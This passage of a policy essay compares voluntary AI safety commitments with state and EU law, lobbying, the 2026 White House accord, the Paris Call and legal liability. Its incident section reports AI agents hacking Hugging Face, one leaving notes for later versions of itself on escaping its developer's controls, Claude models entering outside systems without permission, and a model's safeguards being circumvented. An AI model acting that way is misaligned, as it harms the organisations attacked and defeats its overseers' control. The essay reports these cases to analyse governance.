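| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's legislators also added duties that companies had not generally accepted. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. They also may not make materially false statements about how they follow their own frameworks. Because of this last rule, a developer that breaches its own voluntary policy may also be breaking the law.

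Legislators drew on more than the companies' commitments. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same few researchers, campaigners and companies worked on several of the texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then led the EU code's work on reducing technical risks. Many state laws use a computing-power threshold from Biden's order to decide which models they cover.

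Legislators had much less success with duties that the companies resisted. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains this duty. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also included this requirement at first but lost it after fierce opposition. The laws thus began close to what leading companies already did, as both accounts predict. The main exception is Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, which keeps compulsory outside evaluation, so legislators can build stricter rules on an early transparency law.

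Europe has the closest thing to co-regulation. The AI Act states a developer's duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains in detail how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission's AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

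### Who may rewrite a framework

A company may still change its framework under all three regimes. In California, it does not need permission, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's law is much the same. Signatories of the EU code must send changes to the AI Office, and their frameworks must still contain what the code requires.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how much discretion California's law leaves to developers. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so the company could drop its unconditional pause commitment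 in February 2026 without affecting its legal obligations. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies and wants stricter rules, but her point holds regardless of that interest. An auditor could find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework perfectly and still learn little about whether it had kept its most important promises.

Companies can also dispute what their own rules mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards at that rating against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The Midas Project alleged that the release broke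 SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a complaint from anyone else has no legal effect unless the attorney general takes it up. New York cannot impose penalties before 2027. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began. Ambiguous frameworks will make enforcement harder, because a regulator must establish what a company promised before it can prove a breach.

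The size of the fines also matters. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be nearly $600 million. A company that considered only the fine would not delay a major release by a week to avoid paying $1 million, even if it were certain to be caught, though bad publicity and a lawsuit might cost it more.

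### What companies lobbied for

Critics who say voluntary commitments delay law find their best evidence in OpenAI's record. Its CEO, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system like GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. In May 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks. That summer all three opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required similar frameworks. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to more lawsuits, so the companies' opposition does not prove that they objected to the framework requirement.

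Two proposals OpenAI made in 2025 come closer to the critics' account. In March, its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan included a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. In August, it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had joined the EU code or agreed to federal testing. In both cases, a voluntary agreement would have directly replaced a state's legal duty. OpenAI argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. That is a reasonable argument for replacing state laws with a federal law, but it doesn't justify replacing them with a voluntary commitment.

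Anthropic's conduct fits the other account better. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and Amodei had publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The company also gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards. It did not always favour stricter bills, though. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that an early version of the RAISE Act was too broad and could punish minor technical breaches with fines of millions of dollars. A company can also support transparency laws sincerely and still benefit from them, since it loses a disadvantage when its rivals have to do what it already does.

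OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes state regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Donations of this size probably buy access, but they aren't evidence of what Trump would have done about AI without them.

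Congress has passed neither strict rules nor a replacement for state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked it to override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. The FRONTIER Act, the House proposal on outside evaluators, was still a bill in November. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, has not become law either, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

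Voluntary commitments do not explain much of this deadlock. Congress also failed to regulate frontier AI under Biden, and Trump opposed new rules long before the companies signed anything with him. Lobbying against particular bills better explains why legal duties are missing, above all in California and New York, where legislators wrote audit requirements into bills and then removed them.

### From Mythos to the Hugging Face intrusion

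The administration's position first shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of flaws in widely used software on its own. This alarmed intelligence officials and financial regulators. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the government was considering an order requiring such models to be proven safe before release, but the order Trump signed in June only invited companies to share models early. Later that week, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and its more restricted public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, including its own staff. Anthropic regained access to both after strengthening the safeguards, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

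On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an automated attacker had entered its systems and carried out tens of thousands of actions. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own. Sherman's (2026) *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* explains that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable model. OpenAI later said that the stronger model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that it had deactivated the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* cites a Reuters report that the agents were loose for almost a week and that one left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on escaping OpenAI's controls.

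Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because closed American models refused to examine malicious code. Its chief executive presented this as an argument for open models. GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the intrusion afterwards but did not identify the culprit. Some people credited it with fighting off the attack, but Astral Codex Ten points out that OpenAI's agents had already taken what they were seeking.

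OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a public technical report after a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Researchers had speculated for years that governments would act only after an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that this incident might not bring regulation by itself, but noted that it came only a few months after Mythos. Casar called for mandatory testing and disclosure of security incidents. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, said most existing rules do not cover models that companies use internally.

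Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported an incident of its own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. If companies make promises to relieve pressure for legislation, they had particular reason to make one at this point.

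### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September Trump and the executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta and Brockman for OpenAI. Altman was presenting new products at OpenAI's developer conference that day. During his speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

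Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 commitments. Their absence matters because they develop models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use.

The text, most of which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces, asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
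2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company corrects what they find.

The companies included training, which addressed the gap Wallich had described. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The "morally binding" agreement contains no penalty, although Trump compared it to a constitution.

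The signers left open whether the accord should lead to law. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that the companies will carry them out whether or not anyone requires it. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Basu sees the accord as turning self-regulation into Washington's official response to the summer's failures. It can therefore serve as a draft for legislation, as Amodei's description suggests, or as a substitute for it, as Sacks's does.

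The history of auditing supports the critics. Companies' opposition helped remove compulsory audits from the laws of California and New York, and a year later the largest developers promised voluntary audits. But each of them has now said in writing that outside audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future", which will make it harder for them to tell the next legislature that audits are unworkable. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

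### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published five commitments that the companies had agreed on with its AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider could check |
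|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether it names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Little, unless it publishes them |
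| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | Little, since a company can aim and miss |

The dates are an improvement, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline it accepted. But there is no deadline for completing the audit. Large companies could rename their existing security staff as a safety team, and a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and give it a narrow task. The roadmaps will be more revealing, since each company has to choose its own dates for the technical work and journalists can check later whether it met them.

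The 2023 commitments named more of the dangers that companies should test for than the 2026 accord does, but had no deadlines. They also required public reports, which later helped researchers score the companies. Under the 2026 accord, auditors and staff report to the board. Unless companies publish those reports, researchers could in future confirm that every signer had an auditor, a safety team and a committee, but not whether any of them had found a problem.

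### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

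The Paris Call is weaker than the Washington accord on audits because the words "where appropriate" let a company decide that outside testing is not appropriate for a particular model. Shared alerts could be more useful, since an escaped model can spread across borders and a company that learns of an attack within hours can protect itself. California, New York and the EU already require incident reports to their own authorities, so an agreement to share warnings internationally would add to existing law rather than compete with it. Google and Meta joined only the Washington accord, Microsoft joined only the Paris Call, and OpenAI and Anthropic joined both, so a customer who wants to know what a developer has promised now has to compare several texts.

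### How a promise can acquire legal force

Nobody can sue a company just for breaking the accord. But a public promise can serve as evidence in a case brought on other grounds, and which promises matter depends on the kind of case.

Consumer-protection law covers statements that mislead buyers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order against further deception and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor would similarly mislead buyers. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to disprove. Whether the FTC would act is also uncertain. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the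 authorities that could deal with misuse of AI, although its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the White House task force.

Securities law bars a company that sells shares to the public from misleading investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the company might face unpredictable legal claims. Such warnings mostly protect the company, because investors cannot easily complain later about a danger it disclosed. A specific, false statement that it had followed its safety policy would create more legal risk. American courts tend to dismiss vague expressions of good intentions as "puffery", which no sensible investor relies on. Even a successful claim would compensate shareholders, not people harmed by a model.

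The accord's board committees could have more legal effect than its signers expected. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to oversee a central risk or who ignore clear warnings. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders argued that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety. A court let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A safety committee gives an AI company's directors a better defence against the claim that they failed to monitor safety. But if the committee ignores an auditor's warning, shareholders may be able to use its minutes to show what the directors knew.

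People harmed by a model would more likely sue for negligence, which requires them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts consider what an industry normally does, but they can find it inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried such radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If all six signers hire auditors, a plaintiff could argue that a seventh developer was careless not to. A signer's own policy is also useful evidence that the company knew of a danger and considered a safeguard practical, though breaking an internal policy is not automatically negligence.

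The class action over the Hugging Face intrusion may test some of this. According to Duball, the plaintiffs cite California's computer-fraud law and also SB 53, which they use to support their argument about the models' autonomy. They are using SB 53 indirectly, since private parties cannot collect its penalties. The internal warnings that The New York Times reported could help show that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

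Legal risk also affects how companies write their promises. A lawyer who expects to see a safety policy in court will advise the company to remove dates, numbers and the word "will". Anthropic keeps its legal compliance document thin and leaves its detailed policy voluntary, as one would expect under such a law. A legislature can limit the problem by setting the minimum contents of a framework itself, as the EU's code does, so that a company gains nothing by promising less.
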